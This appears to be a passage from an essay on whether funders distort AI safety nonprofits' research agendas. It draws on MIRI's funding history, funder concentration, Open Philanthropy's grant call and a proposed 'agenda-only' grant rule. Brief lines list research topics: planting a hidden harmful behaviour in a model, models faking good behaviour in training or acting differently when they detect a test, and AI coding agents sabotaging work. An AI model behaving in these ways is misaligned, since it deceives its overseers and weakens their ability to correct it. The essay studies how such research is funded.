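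The HHMI results are good evidence that accomplished scientists use freedom to explore, and they suggest that ordinary project grants hold some of them back. But HHMI tries to choose people who are about to do something remarkable, and its selectors may see promise that doesn't show in a publication record. HHMI investigators also get prestige and generous funding, so nobody can tell how much of the effect comes from freedom alone. A nonprofit that received three years of general support would get some of the same freedom but little of the prestige or funding.

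Scientists' own statements suggest a much larger effect. *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (Collison, Cowen and Hsu, 2021) reports a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, an emergency programme for COVID-19 research that the three had helped to run. About 78% said their research would change "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints.

That number is hard to use. The people asking were critics of slow, restrictive grants and had just given the respondents fast, flexible ones. "A lot" could mean moving to a new field or studying the same question with better methods. Most importantly, answering the question committed the respondents to nothing. A scientist can imagine a new research programme without retraining her staff or going two years without publishing. The scientists in Myers's data revealed their preferences by deciding whether to put weeks into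 a real application.

The survey is still consistent with Myers's findings. A scientist may want to work on something quite different, yet it may still take a lot of money to move her, especially to a topic that somebody else has picked. Myers worries that high switching costs trap scientists in work that is easy to fund but less valuable to society, and he knew of no grant meant simply to let a laboratory change its focus. If he is right, some of the 78% know what they would rather do but cannot spare the years it would take to switch.

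Scientists' behaviour gives mixed support to their stated wish to change their research. HHMI investigators explored more. The British scientists had more freedom once their grants ended, but mostly went back to their earlier interests, which may have been what they valued most or what they could get funded next. A fair guess is that many scientists would change something if funders let them, but that far fewer than 78% would change a lot within a few years.

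### Thinner evidence on nonprofits

Nobody has made an estimate like Myers's for nonprofits. Universities employ thousands of researchers who publish papers, while a nonprofit's plans are mostly private and its work may be a campaign or a newsroom. In one of the few figures available, three of 52 charities (about 6%) told Tremblay-Boire that they had complied with a funder's demand.

Newsrooms are a useful comparison because journalists, like researchers, think they should choose their own subjects. For *The New Advertisers*, Ferrucci and Nelson (2019) interviewed 40 journalists and foundation employees about how foundation money affects journalism. They concluded that foundations influence newsrooms through what they choose to fund, including projects to engage audiences. Interviewing both groups was a strength, since a journalist may see pressure where a programme officer sees help. But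 the study has no comparison group of newsrooms without foundation money, and commercial newsrooms were also trying to attract audiences in those years. Interviews can establish that this kind of influence exists and how it feels to the people involved, but a director can't use them to estimate whether it occurs in one grant out of three or one out of 30.

The closest work to AI safety concerns "AI for social good", the use of AI on problems such as public health and farming. *Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements from 23 funders, representing about $410 million. The researchers looked for recurring themes in how the funders described the social problem, what results they expected and how they thought a project should proceed.

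Funders often expected technical products. Some documents described AI as certain to help and contained little about the particular people or places it was meant to serve. Most funders encouraged collaboration between disciplines, but they usually expected communities to comment only when it was too late to change a project's scope. Some funders instead chose narrower problems, acknowledged AI's risks and judged success by its benefits to the community.

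Lin and colleagues studied what funders write and did not measure what their grantees then did. An applicant might copy the funder's language without changing its work, or the funder might have copied the language of its favourite grantees. As evidence of an effect, they cite earlier interviews with staff of community organisations, who said that funders' agendas had affected their goals, choice of solutions and definition of success. Earlier research also found that some mission-driven organisations took up data projects at the expense of their original missions. The funders' documents make those accounts more believable, since funders were asking for what the staff described, but they don't show how common the effect is.

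### Applying this to AI safety

Myers's $4 million would be a poor guide to how much money it would take to change an AI safety nonprofit's agenda, because the nonprofit has fewer other sources of funding. A biomedical scientist who disliked a targeted call could enter a large open competition instead. In the data Myers used to compare winners with losers, an average group of open applications had 159 winners, compared with nine for a targeted call. An AI safety nonprofit might have only two or three funders that could pay for its next year. It will probably change its agenda for much less money than the scientists would, and it may have to accept a topic they would have ignored.

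Tenure widens this difference. A tenured professor who loses a grant may have to lay off her staff, but she usually keeps her job and can return to her old question when a project ends. This may be one reason so many scientists drifted back to their earlier interests. Few people at a small nonprofit can do the same. If the organisation has hired for the funded topic and lost the people who knew the old one, it may have nobody to resume the earlier work.

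The studies also follow individuals, and an organisation can change direction without anyone changing topic. When the nonprofit in the earlier example hires four evaluation specialists for a grant, all four continue their previous kind of work. A measure like Myers's would record no movement, even though the organisation now does a different mix of work. Individual researchers' reluctance to switch therefore does little to keep an organisation's agenda from changing. It could even make a change last longer, since it will take a lot of money to move the four specialists to anything else.

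Researchers who do switch topics probably find it easier in AI safety than in biomedicine. Much of the field's equipment is computing, which can be used for many different projects, and an engineer who has built interpretability tools can use many of the same skills to test models. Conceptual research may be an exception, because a person can spend years learning to make progress on a single problem. No one has estimated how hard it is to switch topics in AI safety, and the difficulty could vary a great deal, even between two groups in the same building.

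Shared beliefs make the effect of money harder to detect. In AI safety, funders and grantees often read the same arguments and can come to favour the same topic at the same time. A researcher who counted grants and papers would then find a close alignment like the one Brady and colleagues reported, even if every group would have made the same choice with its own money. Agreement also makes steering less harmful on average, because the grantee probably already ranks the funder's preferred topic highly. Groups that disagree with the prevailing view are the exception, because they have the most reason to resist a funder's preferences and the fewest other places to apply.

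The finding that should carry over best is that people respond mainly to funding calls close to what they already do. An AI safety group is unlikely to take a grant to predict crop yields, so its director doesn't need a policy to prevent it. She is more likely to be tempted by a project that uses the same staff and skills as her best one but is lower on her list of priorities. Myers measured the distance between topics, but topics that are close together can still differ greatly in value. In the earlier example, the group wants to know why a model behaves differently when it detects a test, while its funder would rather pay for a benchmark. The two proposals would share most of their rare terms and be scored as similar, even if the group thought the first was worth more than twice as much as the second.

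## How funders have shaped AI safety nonprofits

AI safety has no equivalent of Myers's data, so the evidence comes from individual organisations whose dealings with funders became public. The best documented is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It has published details of its income in several years since 2013, and in 2016 a large funder explained at length why it doubted MIRI's research but would still fund some of it.

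### MIRI before the large grants

MIRI started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and for years mostly wrote and spoke about the risks of AI. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to mathematical research, which it called Agent Foundations. The problems it studied included how a computer system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has no time to check, and how a system could reason reliably about programs like itself.

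MIRI made this change without relying on grants. In the fundraising year that began in March 2013, it received about $1.66 million from donors and nothing from grantmakers apart from Google Grants, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). Jed McCaleb gave $525,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP, Peter Thiel gave $250,000 and Jaan Tallinn gave $100,000. These three gave over half the total, so MIRI already depended on a few people.

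There is little sign that MIRI's donors chose its research, though. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI and later joined Open Philanthropy, asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 why they gave. Of about 35 who replied, nearly all said the mission was highly important, and about half mentioned the new technical research. Twenty-one had first found MIRI through the blog posts of its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Most of these donors seem to have read MIRI's arguments first and paid for the work afterwards. The survey could not detect anyone who disliked the new direction and had stopped giving.

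In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that makes grants on AI risk, gave MIRI $250,000 over three years for its main research programme. MIRI was already doing that work, so the grant expanded its existing plan rather than distorting its agenda. The grant was also too small to test MIRI's independence, at about 5% of a year's spending.

### A funder that doubted the agenda

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI was spending about $2 million a year, and the grant would have let it hire four to six more researchers.

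Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months, all from the Agent Foundations agenda. Four technical advisers and eight academics reviewed the papers, and programme officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. With one clear exception, the reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. The advisers thought the five results together were about what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would do much to make AI safe, especially if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

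Open Philanthropy acknowledged the weaknesses of its review. MIRI had predicted that reviewers with limited time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. The sample leaned towards newer staff, at Open Philanthropy's request. The academics never saw the fifth result, on "logical induction", because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics for longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

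Open Philanthropy decided against making the larger grant and gave $500,000 of general support. It thought that its judgement might be wrong, that few other funders would support such unusual work, and that MIRI had done good in the past in ways nobody could have predicted, such as drawing early attention to the problem of giving an AI system the right values. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the staff time spent on the review, a cost applicants usually bear themselves.

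This was not agenda distortion, because MIRI could spend the $500,000 on the research that Open Philanthropy doubted. But the refusal still left fewer people working on Agent Foundations than there would otherwise have been. This resembles funder selection, except that the funder was choosing how fast an organisation would grow, not whether it would survive.

The grant did create some future pressure on MIRI. Open Philanthropy expected to reassess MIRI in two years and said it would then probably need to see a stronger case for the existing research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit. MIRI had announced the machine learning work in May 2016, before it received the grant, so the grant did not cause it, though the prospect of a grant might have. The two organisations had been talking for years, and Open Philanthropy believed that safety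 research should stay close to cutting-edge machine learning. MIRI may have found that argument persuasive, or it may have taken up the work to attract funding, and the dates alone don't show which.

Open Philanthropy's next grant makes it less likely that funding distorted MIRI's agenda. Open Philanthropy renewed its support early, with $3.75 million over three years, which raised MIRI's annual support to two and a half times its previous level. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) attributes the renewal mainly to an outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of the work on logical induction, a result the academics had not seen in 2016. That work came from MIRI's old agenda, Agent Foundations, rather than its new one, so if MIRI had abandoned Agent Foundations to please Open Philanthropy, it would have given up the research that changed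 Open Philanthropy's mind.

Open Philanthropy remained sceptical on balance, but now thought MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It also worried less about what a large grant would signal, because it had by then made several other large grants in the field. It had set the 2016 amount partly to show how strongly it endorsed MIRI, which suggests that a leading funder's grants can also influence other donors.

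In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $2.65 million in general support over two years, and it lists $7.7 million for 2020. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) records $6.24 million for that year, so the rest presumably came from another donor. The only restricted grant among these was $150,000 from Open Philanthropy for stipends to help programmers move into AI safety.

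### MIRI changes course

Technical research remained MIRI's main focus until about 2022. MIRI then turned to warning the public and policymakers about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and working out how governments could halt its development. A MIRI employee has since said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 did not succeed. MIRI still supports a little technical research.

Open Philanthropy's doubts about MIRI's progress therefore look reasonable in hindsight. Deep learning has also driven the advances in AI since 2016, and Open Philanthropy's advisers thought Agent Foundations was least likely to help in that case. But MIRI's change of course doesn't confirm Open Philanthropy's other judgement in 2016, that different safety research was more promising. MIRI now argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so it has little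 confidence in the alternatives either. Open Philanthropy and MIRI may still disagree about the promise of those alternatives as much as they did in 2016.

Money probably does not explain MIRI's change of strategy. Large donations in 2020 and 2021 had left MIRI with enough reserves to go six years without a fundraiser, so it could choose a new strategy before finding funders for it. When it next held a fundraiser, in late 2025, it said it did not know how many past funders would support the new work (MIRI, 2025), a risk that an organisation choosing its strategy to attract funding would not normally take.

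In its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI aimed to raise $6 million to bring its reserves up to two years of spending, at about $8 million a year. About 350 people gave, and the $3.4 million raised included a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (June 2026) reports that early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz gave more than 60% of the total from the fundraiser and these two donations.

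These donations supported a strategy that MIRI had already chosen, so they are not evidence of distortion. But they show how much an organisation's prospects can depend on a few wealthy donors. MIRI noted that it had received substantial support from people with wealth in cryptocurrency during boom years, and that cryptocurrency prices were down for much of the last quarter of 2025. A nonprofit with equally good ideas but no wealthy donors might have had to shrink or take up work that a grantmaker wanted.

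### How concentrated the money is

MIRI could turn to individual donors when Open Philanthropy hesitated. Many AI safety groups have no such donors, so their position depends on how many institutional funders they can approach. The table uses estimates from Manifund that predate the results of the 2026 rounds at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, so the forecasts for those two are lower than more recent figures. Two of the smaller funders have no separate forecast, so their giving is assumed to be the same in both years. The shares do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

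| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 72% | $1,000M | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $350M | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | 14% |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $30M | 2% |
| Six smaller funders | $29M | 5% | $63M | 4% |

Economists summarise this kind of concentration by squaring each share, adding the squares and dividing one by the total:

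N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

If ten funders each gave a tenth of the money, N would be 10. For 2025 it is about 1.8, so funding was more concentrated than if two funders had each given half. For 2026 it would be about 2.7.

The improvement is uncertain. Coefficient's billion dollars covers all catastrophic risks, so its share for AI alone may be lower. But Longview's $350 million comes from doubling an estimate for the first half of the year, and without the OpenAI Foundation, which nobody can apply to, Coefficient's expected share rises to 65%. Moskovitz, a donor to Coefficient, is also helping to pay for Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders.

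Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, proposes a better test for a single nonprofit: whether anyone else could become its majority funder if the main one left. Lewars thinks the answer is no for many of Coefficient's grantees. The size of other funders' grants supports this view. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended money for 89 organisations in 2025, mostly for work on AI. The recommendations averaged about $400,000 per organisation, so a group the size of MIRI would need some 20 such grants to cover a year's costs.

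Lewars has also sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. If funders distort agendas, we would expect such questions before anyone writes an application. But he doesn't say whether the answer changed any plans, or whether the organisations worked on AI safety. He advises wealthy donors and runs his own fund, and he acknowledges that he would benefit if donors spread their money more widely.

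### Which research the largest funder asked for

A funder this large influences research whenever it publishes a list of topics. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical research listed 21 areas in five groups. A star marked the funder's favourite areas, and a dagger marked those where proposals had to meet a high standard.

| Group of research areas | Starred | Unmarked | Dagger |
|---|---|---|---|
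| Attacking and defending AI systems in tests | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour, such as faking good behaviour in training | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Understanding and using a model's internal workings | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Principled theories of how AI systems behave | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the starred areas involved experiments on existing language models. One was to hide a harmful behaviour in a model and see whether standard safety training could remove it. The areas with daggers were new types of model that would be easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. These are harder to evaluate, and the last two resemble the MIRI work that reviewers struggled to judge in 2016.

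The high bar for new approaches fits awkwardly with the funder's own reasoning. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy said it was far from confident that any existing safety technique would keep working on superhuman systems, and that the remaining problem seemed to require fundamental research. One might expect a funder with that view to make new approaches a priority. But a high bar can be sensible even for an extremely important topic if most proposals are poor and bad ones are hard to spot.

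But applicants respond to the marks, not the reasons behind them. The funder had told any researcher with one idea in a starred area and another in a daggered one which to submit, and the advice was easy to follow because applying took only a 300-word expression of interest. The call also invited people who had barely thought about the topics, so it probably brought in some new researchers as well as redirecting existing ones.

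Nobody has published the evidence needed to tell these effects apart. It would have to cover what applicants planned before the call and what they did afterwards. It would also have to include rejected applicants, since the rejected Swedish applicants moved towards their call's topic too. The call clearly shows what a dominant funder wanted and gives good reason to expect some funder selection, but it doesn't show that any nonprofit changed its plans.

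### The dispute over Good Ventures

In 2024 a dispute began over funder preferences that were harder for applicants to see than a published list. Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, provided most of the money for the grants Open Philanthropy recommended, and it had decided to stop funding some kinds of work.

Critics within the AI safety community said the decision went much further than withdrawing from a few areas. They said a group that did any work on an excluded subject, such as whether AI systems might be sentient, could lose funding for its other work too, however good that work was. They thought Good Ventures was avoiding right-of-centre policy groups and people who might embarrass it, and they named MIRI and Lightcone, which runs the online forum LessWrong, among the organisations that could no longer get funding. They also complained that Open Philanthropy had not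 explained the limits clearly, so grantees had to guess what was allowed and were safest staying well away from anything that might offend.

Muehlhauser, by then working on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, gave a different account. He said that every funder his organisation advised had its own preferences and restrictions, and that Good Ventures was among the most open and flexible funders of AI work. A refusal often meant only that another funder was a better fit. Open Philanthropy also advised more than 20 other donors, and in the previous year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had stopped funding. He added that grantees were free to disagree with their funder, and that several regularly criticised the leading AI companies.

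Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, though he said the boundaries were fuzzy and much narrower than critics claimed. He and the critics disagreed mainly about how much this mattered. Muehlhauser said the main shortage was of promising right-of-centre projects rather than money, since his team had searched for years and found few. One critic replied that the funders' own choices had kept them from meeting the people who could do such work.

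A funder will receive few good proposals if few capable people want to start such groups, or if capable people have heard that the largest funder won't fund them. A shortage of good applications therefore can't show which explanation is right, and the groups that people were deterred from founding leave no records to count.

For organisations that lost their funding, the evidence points to selection by the funder. There is weaker evidence that the surviving groups changed their plans. Critics said that several organisations had received strong hints that they could lose all their funding if they started work in an excluded area. One critic also had the impression that a grantee had been pressured to train newcomers instead of doing research it thought more important. These reports are second-hand and come partly from private conversations, and the critics admitted that some of their inferences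 were speculative. Muehlhauser knew more about the decisions but had his employer's reputation to protect. A dated plan that included an excluded project, followed by an internal record of why the group dropped it, would be much better evidence than either side has published.

If the critics were right, this pressure would be hard to detect with the agenda-only rule. A group that drops a project to keep its general support has not accepted a grant for anything outside its agenda. Its grants would all comply with the rule, even though fear of losing money had determined which planned projects it was willing to pursue.

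Some of the complaints were soon out of date. By early 2026 MIRI had received Moskovitz's $10 million, and that year he became one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons. The critics may still have been right in 2024, since a donor can change his mind, or be willing to support a group personally but not through his foundation. But a nonprofit that had redesigned its agenda to fit the restrictions would have adapted to limits that soon changed.

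### Research or advocacy

Other critics think funders favour one type of work over others. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* recounts Tristan Williams's argument that donors were giving too little to advocacy that presents policy ideas to legislators. His example was the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for AI safety laws and closed in 2025 for lack of money.

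The centre's executive director made the fullest case that funders favoured research over advocacy. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and that the funders' own teams had about four people with a research background for every one with a background in political advocacy. He suspected that grantmakers were more comfortable with work that resembled their own. He said that researchers had already produced about a dozen good policy ideas that nobody was turning into bills. Five institutional funders had turned his group down, and he complained that none had told him how it scored applications or what results it expected.

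Open Philanthropy had given him reasons, though no scores. It admired the centre's thinking on policy but doubted its political skills and thought its lobbying record, while better than expected, was not strong enough. It also set an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) organisations because money for them is scarce. This US tax status allows much more lobbying but gives donors less favourable tax treatment. Open Philanthropy did fund some of these groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, which received large grants for both its lobbying and its charitable work, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*.

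The centre's closure is a case of funder selection, because the centre kept its plans and ran out of money. It is weak evidence of a general bias against advocacy, since a rival doing similar work was well funded and the director was judging funders that had rejected him. His broader point has more support, because Muehlhauser agreed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI funding had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge. Muehlhauser defended this as a response to uncertainty. When nobody knows which risks are worst or what would reduce them, he argued, it makes sense to pay for people and evidence before promoting particular solutions. Whether that balance is still right depends largely on how soon very powerful AI arrives, and a funder who expects it within a few years should find the case for advocacy stronger.

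As a remedy, the director proposed that funders publish criteria and award points, for instance for meetings with legislators. A grantmaker objected that groups would then hold hundreds of pointless meetings. The director replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings and overrule the total if it seemed wrong.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model partly supports the grantmaker's proposal. Extra criteria help if they measure what the existing ones miss, but some of the most valuable advocacy, such as earning a sceptical official's trust over several years, may be impossible to measure. The proposal would also make agenda distortion easier. The director said that if he had known what funders expected, he might have refocused his group's work to achieve it, or declined the money at the start. Applicants deserve to know what a funder wants, but more precise knowledge makes it easier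 for them to reshape their plans to match.

### New money from AI companies

In 2026 the number of people who could fund AI safety on a large scale began to grow, mostly because AI companies have made their founders and employees rich. Lewars puts the potential windfall from AI wealth at $37 billion or more across all causes. He doubts that Coefficient and GiveWell, a charity evaluator focused on global health, can soon give away much more than a combined $2.8 billion a year, which is double their recent total. Some of the new money will therefore have to wait or go through other funders.

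According to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation has started making grants with a team of two. Its programme on AI risks covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Because the foundation's wealth is a stake in OpenAI, it would be surprising if it funded a group that campaigns to stop companies like OpenAI from building superintelligence. There is no record of the foundation refusing such a group, and there may never be one, because it doesn't take applications.

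Having more funders should weaken each one's influence over nonprofits, because nonprofits will have alternatives. If each of 15 funders independently has a 10% chance of backing an unusual but excellent project, the project has a 79% chance of being funded (1 − 0.9¹⁵). The same is true of a harmful project that each funder has a 10% chance of backing. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic of them determines what happens. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

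Lewars's answer is a small number of professional funders who compare notes. This would prevent some bad grants, but the funders would no longer decide independently, so some unusual good projects would also lose their chance. It is hard to keep only the benefit because nobody can reliably tell unusual good projects from bad ones, which is the reason for wanting several funders in the first place.

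The new funders may not be very independent. Lewars expects them to compete for the few experienced grantmakers, and they may hire people with similar views. Some of the donors have also been part of the field for years. Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, two of the Anthropic co-founders who have pledged to give away most of their equity, were among the four advisers who helped Open Philanthropy assess MIRI in 2016. If their money goes through new foundations, a nonprofit will have more places to apply, but those foundations may make some of the same judgements.

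Groups that test or criticise AI companies face a separate problem when their donors hold shares in AI companies. These donors gain when the companies do well, so a grantee may soften a report without being asked. Some groups, such as METR, which measures what AI models can do, already limit whose money they accept. So far there are no public cases of a nonprofit changing its agenda to suit these donors, but most of their money has yet to arrive.

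## Deciding whether to accept a grant

A nonprofit that turns down money from AI companies can still drift from its research agenda, because a foundation with no stake in AI may pay it for work it would never have chosen. The agenda-only rule limits what a grant can be for. A nonprofit can state it as a promise: "We accept a grant only for work that was on our research agenda before the funder offered to pay for it." General support always meets the rule, since the nonprofit can spend it on its top priority.

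People have worried that grants distort research agendas for nearly as long as the AI safety field has existed. In an early online discussion of whether AI safety researchers should work at universities, one participant pointed to the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford. The institute was funded mostly by donations, chiefly from James Martin, and the participant thought this let it study important topics instead of slanting its work towards "the latest grant fad". The participant acknowledged that grants had also played important roles there, and named no project that the institute would otherwise have had to change. Martin may simply have liked what Bostrom wanted to study. The comment explains why someone might want to take grants only for planned work, but it is weak evidence that private donations protect an agenda.

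### Rules that nonprofits publish

No AI safety organisation seems to have published the agenda-only rule as its grant policy. The closest equivalent is in *Funders*, by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that gathers data on AI and tests models. Before working with a company or government, Epoch asks whether the project will deepen Epoch's understanding of AI, whether Epoch can publish the work with full editorial independence, whether Epoch will learn from the partner, and whether the price is at least what industry consultants would charge, so that Epoch does not subsidise the client. Epoch says it has "an opinionated view" of which questions matter most and chooses projects accordingly.

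These questions cover partnerships and contracts, and Epoch does not say whether it applies them to ordinary grants. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $22.7 million of general support in October 2026, but it also gave $2.74 million in March specifically for a public tracker of data centres. A list of grants cannot show whether Epoch had planned the tracker before Coefficient offered to pay for it.

Other groups restrict which donors they accept money from. GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* says that GovAI, which studies how to govern AI, does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations. IAPS's *Governance* says that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has a similar ban and also refuses any money that might compromise its intellectual independence. A ban on corporate money alone would still let a charitable foundation commission a paper that nobody on the staff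 would have chosen to write.

The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, takes no corporate money and says that its funding is generally not earmarked for specific projects. MIRI goes further. Sabien, who works there, says MIRI sees itself as asking for money only from donors who will back a range of experiments knowing that many will fail, and that donors who want to buy a specific product should send it less. This comes close to refusing all restricted grants, which is easier for an organisation with MIRI's donors than for most.

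Under its *Intellectual Independence Policy*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in a neighbouring field, accepts money only from donors who do not seek to influence its research or recommendations. The institute probably has a narrow kind of influence in mind, because read literally the policy would exclude any foundation that publishes a list of topics to steer what people study. Most policies of this sort protect a report's conclusions, but funders could still choose all the questions an organisation studies, even if it answers them honestly.

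### From an agenda to a decision

A director can apply the agenda-only rule in seven steps:

1. Before fundraising starts, write down the projects most worth doing, in order, and date the list.
2. When an offer arrives, find the project on the list that it would pay for.
3. Ask whether the organisation would start that project next if the same sum came without restrictions.
4. Work out the project's full cost, including senior staff's time.
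5. Check the terms of the grant.
6. Record the decision and the reasons for it before signing.
7. Once a year, compare how staff spent their time with the ranking.

Writing the agenda takes work. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser recalled spending over a hundred hours on the first strategic plan of the organisation that became MIRI. He consulted everyone who worked there, the board ratified the plan, and the organisation published it. A ranked list of projects should take less time, but board approval and publication are worth copying because they make it harder to change the list quietly. Each entry needs a question, a first piece of work and a rough number of staff.

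Researchers should do the ranking before anyone tells them what funders want, and as if the next year's money came with no restrictions. When someone asked Muehlhauser in 2011 what he would do with $10 million or $100 million, he said he would try to recruit the world's best mathematicians and AI researchers, and that deciding how to spend that much would be a big project in itself.

Sometimes an organisation has no single ranking to write down because its leaders disagree. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* describes two organisers of a programme for aspiring researchers who disagreed about AI risk. One believed that making advanced AI safe was impossible and wanted only projects aimed at stopping AI progress. They split the programme into two streams, and each chose the projects for one. Separate lists that reflect what each person believes are more useful than a compromise that neither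 believes, because a vague compromise would allow almost any grant.

When checking whether a grant fits the agenda, a director can ignore changes in how the proposal explains the work. A member of MIRI's board once distinguished between putting effort into explaining research a group is already doing and choosing research because it will be easy to explain. Explaining existing work often improves it, since people find gaps in their reasoning when they write it down.

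An organisation can use the question about unrestricted money to identify grants that are as good as general support. If a grant pays for the project the organisation would have started next anyway, the restriction has little effect on its plans. A grant for a project already under way can be just as good, because it frees general support for the next one.

Some funders rule out that second kind of grant. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". A project can meet this condition and still follow the agenda-only rule, which favours work that a group already wants to do, if the group wants to do the project next but has no money for it. Projects that the group has already funded would fail the institute's condition, and projects far down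 its list would fail the group's own test, so such a grant best suits the first unfunded project on the list.

Applying for government money can add a lot of work to a project. *AI safety orgs should apply for government grants* cites a study in which Australian researchers spent an average of 34 working days on each proposal. If one proposal in five succeeded, each success would take 170 days of writing, or most of a working year. The director therefore needs to apply the rule before the group starts writing a proposal. Once an offer arrives, the group has already spent that time, and turning the money down will feel like a waste.

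Payment terms can make even a well-chosen grant hard to manage. The Challenge Fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports on its milestones. A £200,000 grant spread evenly over a year comes to nearly £17,000 a month, so if a milestone is late and the institute holds back three payments, the grantee has to cover £50,000 from other funds. A group with small reserves might rush the research to reach the milestone.

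A written record also protects whoever has to decline a grant. *University donations* (Basken, 2019) quotes Ángel Cabrera, then president of George Mason University, as saying that vague policies "put fundraisers and deans at risk" because they had to rely on their own judgement about what was acceptable. The record should list who decided, which project the grant matched, what staff would otherwise have done, and whether the organisation would want the grant renewed.

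### An offer for the fifth project

Suppose a nonprofit with nine researchers wrote a ranked list of six projects in January. Its unrestricted money covers the first three. In June a foundation offers $500,000 for two researcher-years on the fifth project, a benchmark that tests whether AI models admit their mistakes. A researcher-year costs $250,000, so the offer covers the full cost.

The foundation wants the researcher who leads the second project to run the benchmark. She would spend 0.6 of a year on it, and new hires would do the other 1.4 researcher-years. The table shows how many researcher-years each project would get over the next twelve months. The last column shows the split under a revised offer that the director later negotiates.

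| Project, in order of rank | No grant | Original offer | Revised offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why models behave differently when they detect a test | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2. Catching sabotage by AI coding agents | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 3. Repeating other groups' most important experiments | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4. Whether safety training survives later training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Benchmark on admitting mistakes | 0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
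| 6. Survey of monitoring tools | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9.0 | 10.4 | 11.0 |

The original offer meets the rule's literal wording, because the benchmark was on the agenda five months before the foundation offered to fund it. But the grant would take a fifth of the staff time from the second-ranked project. The $150,000 freed from the lead researcher's salary would help only if the nonprofit could replace her quickly.

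Asking what the organisation would do next with unrestricted money reveals the problem, since the answer is project 4. But it would be too strict to refuse every grant for anything lower. The foundation's money cannot pay for project 4, so if new people could do all the work on the benchmark, refusing the grant would gain project 4 nothing. A better rule protects the work higher up the list:

> We accept a grant only for work that was on our research agenda before the funder offered to pay for it, and only if every higher-ranked project keeps the staff, money and management time it would have had without the grant.

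The comparison is between what each project would have with the grant and what it would have had without it, because a grant can also displace work that has not started. For example, the nonprofit may have expected a donation in October that would pay for project 4. If the only person who can hire for project 4 will be busy hiring for the benchmark, the original offer fails for that reason too.

Before refusing a grant, the director can propose a different use for the money. Basken writes that in the late 1970s a group of Princeton alumni offered to endow a chair in "free enterprise". The university's president said this didn't fit the curriculum and suggested "the history of American law" instead, and the donors agreed. They then asked him to give the chair to Robert Bork, a prominent conservative lawyer. The president refused to make that a condition of the gift but passed the name on.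 The history department is said to have offered Bork the job. The donors still influenced who was asked to fill the chair, even after its subject had been moved closer to what Princeton wanted to teach.

In the example, the director first asks the foundation to pay for project 4. The foundation wants the benchmark, but agrees to wait until the nonprofit has hired two people to build it. The lead researcher on project 2 will advise them for about one day a fortnight, and the foundation adds $25,000 for her time. Project 2 still loses 0.1 of a researcher-year. Read literally, the stricter rule would forbid even this, so the nonprofit needs a small allowance, perhaps 5% of the staff time of any higher-ranked project. The limit has to cover all its grants together, or five grants that each took 4% of a project's staff time could take 20% in total without breaking the rule.

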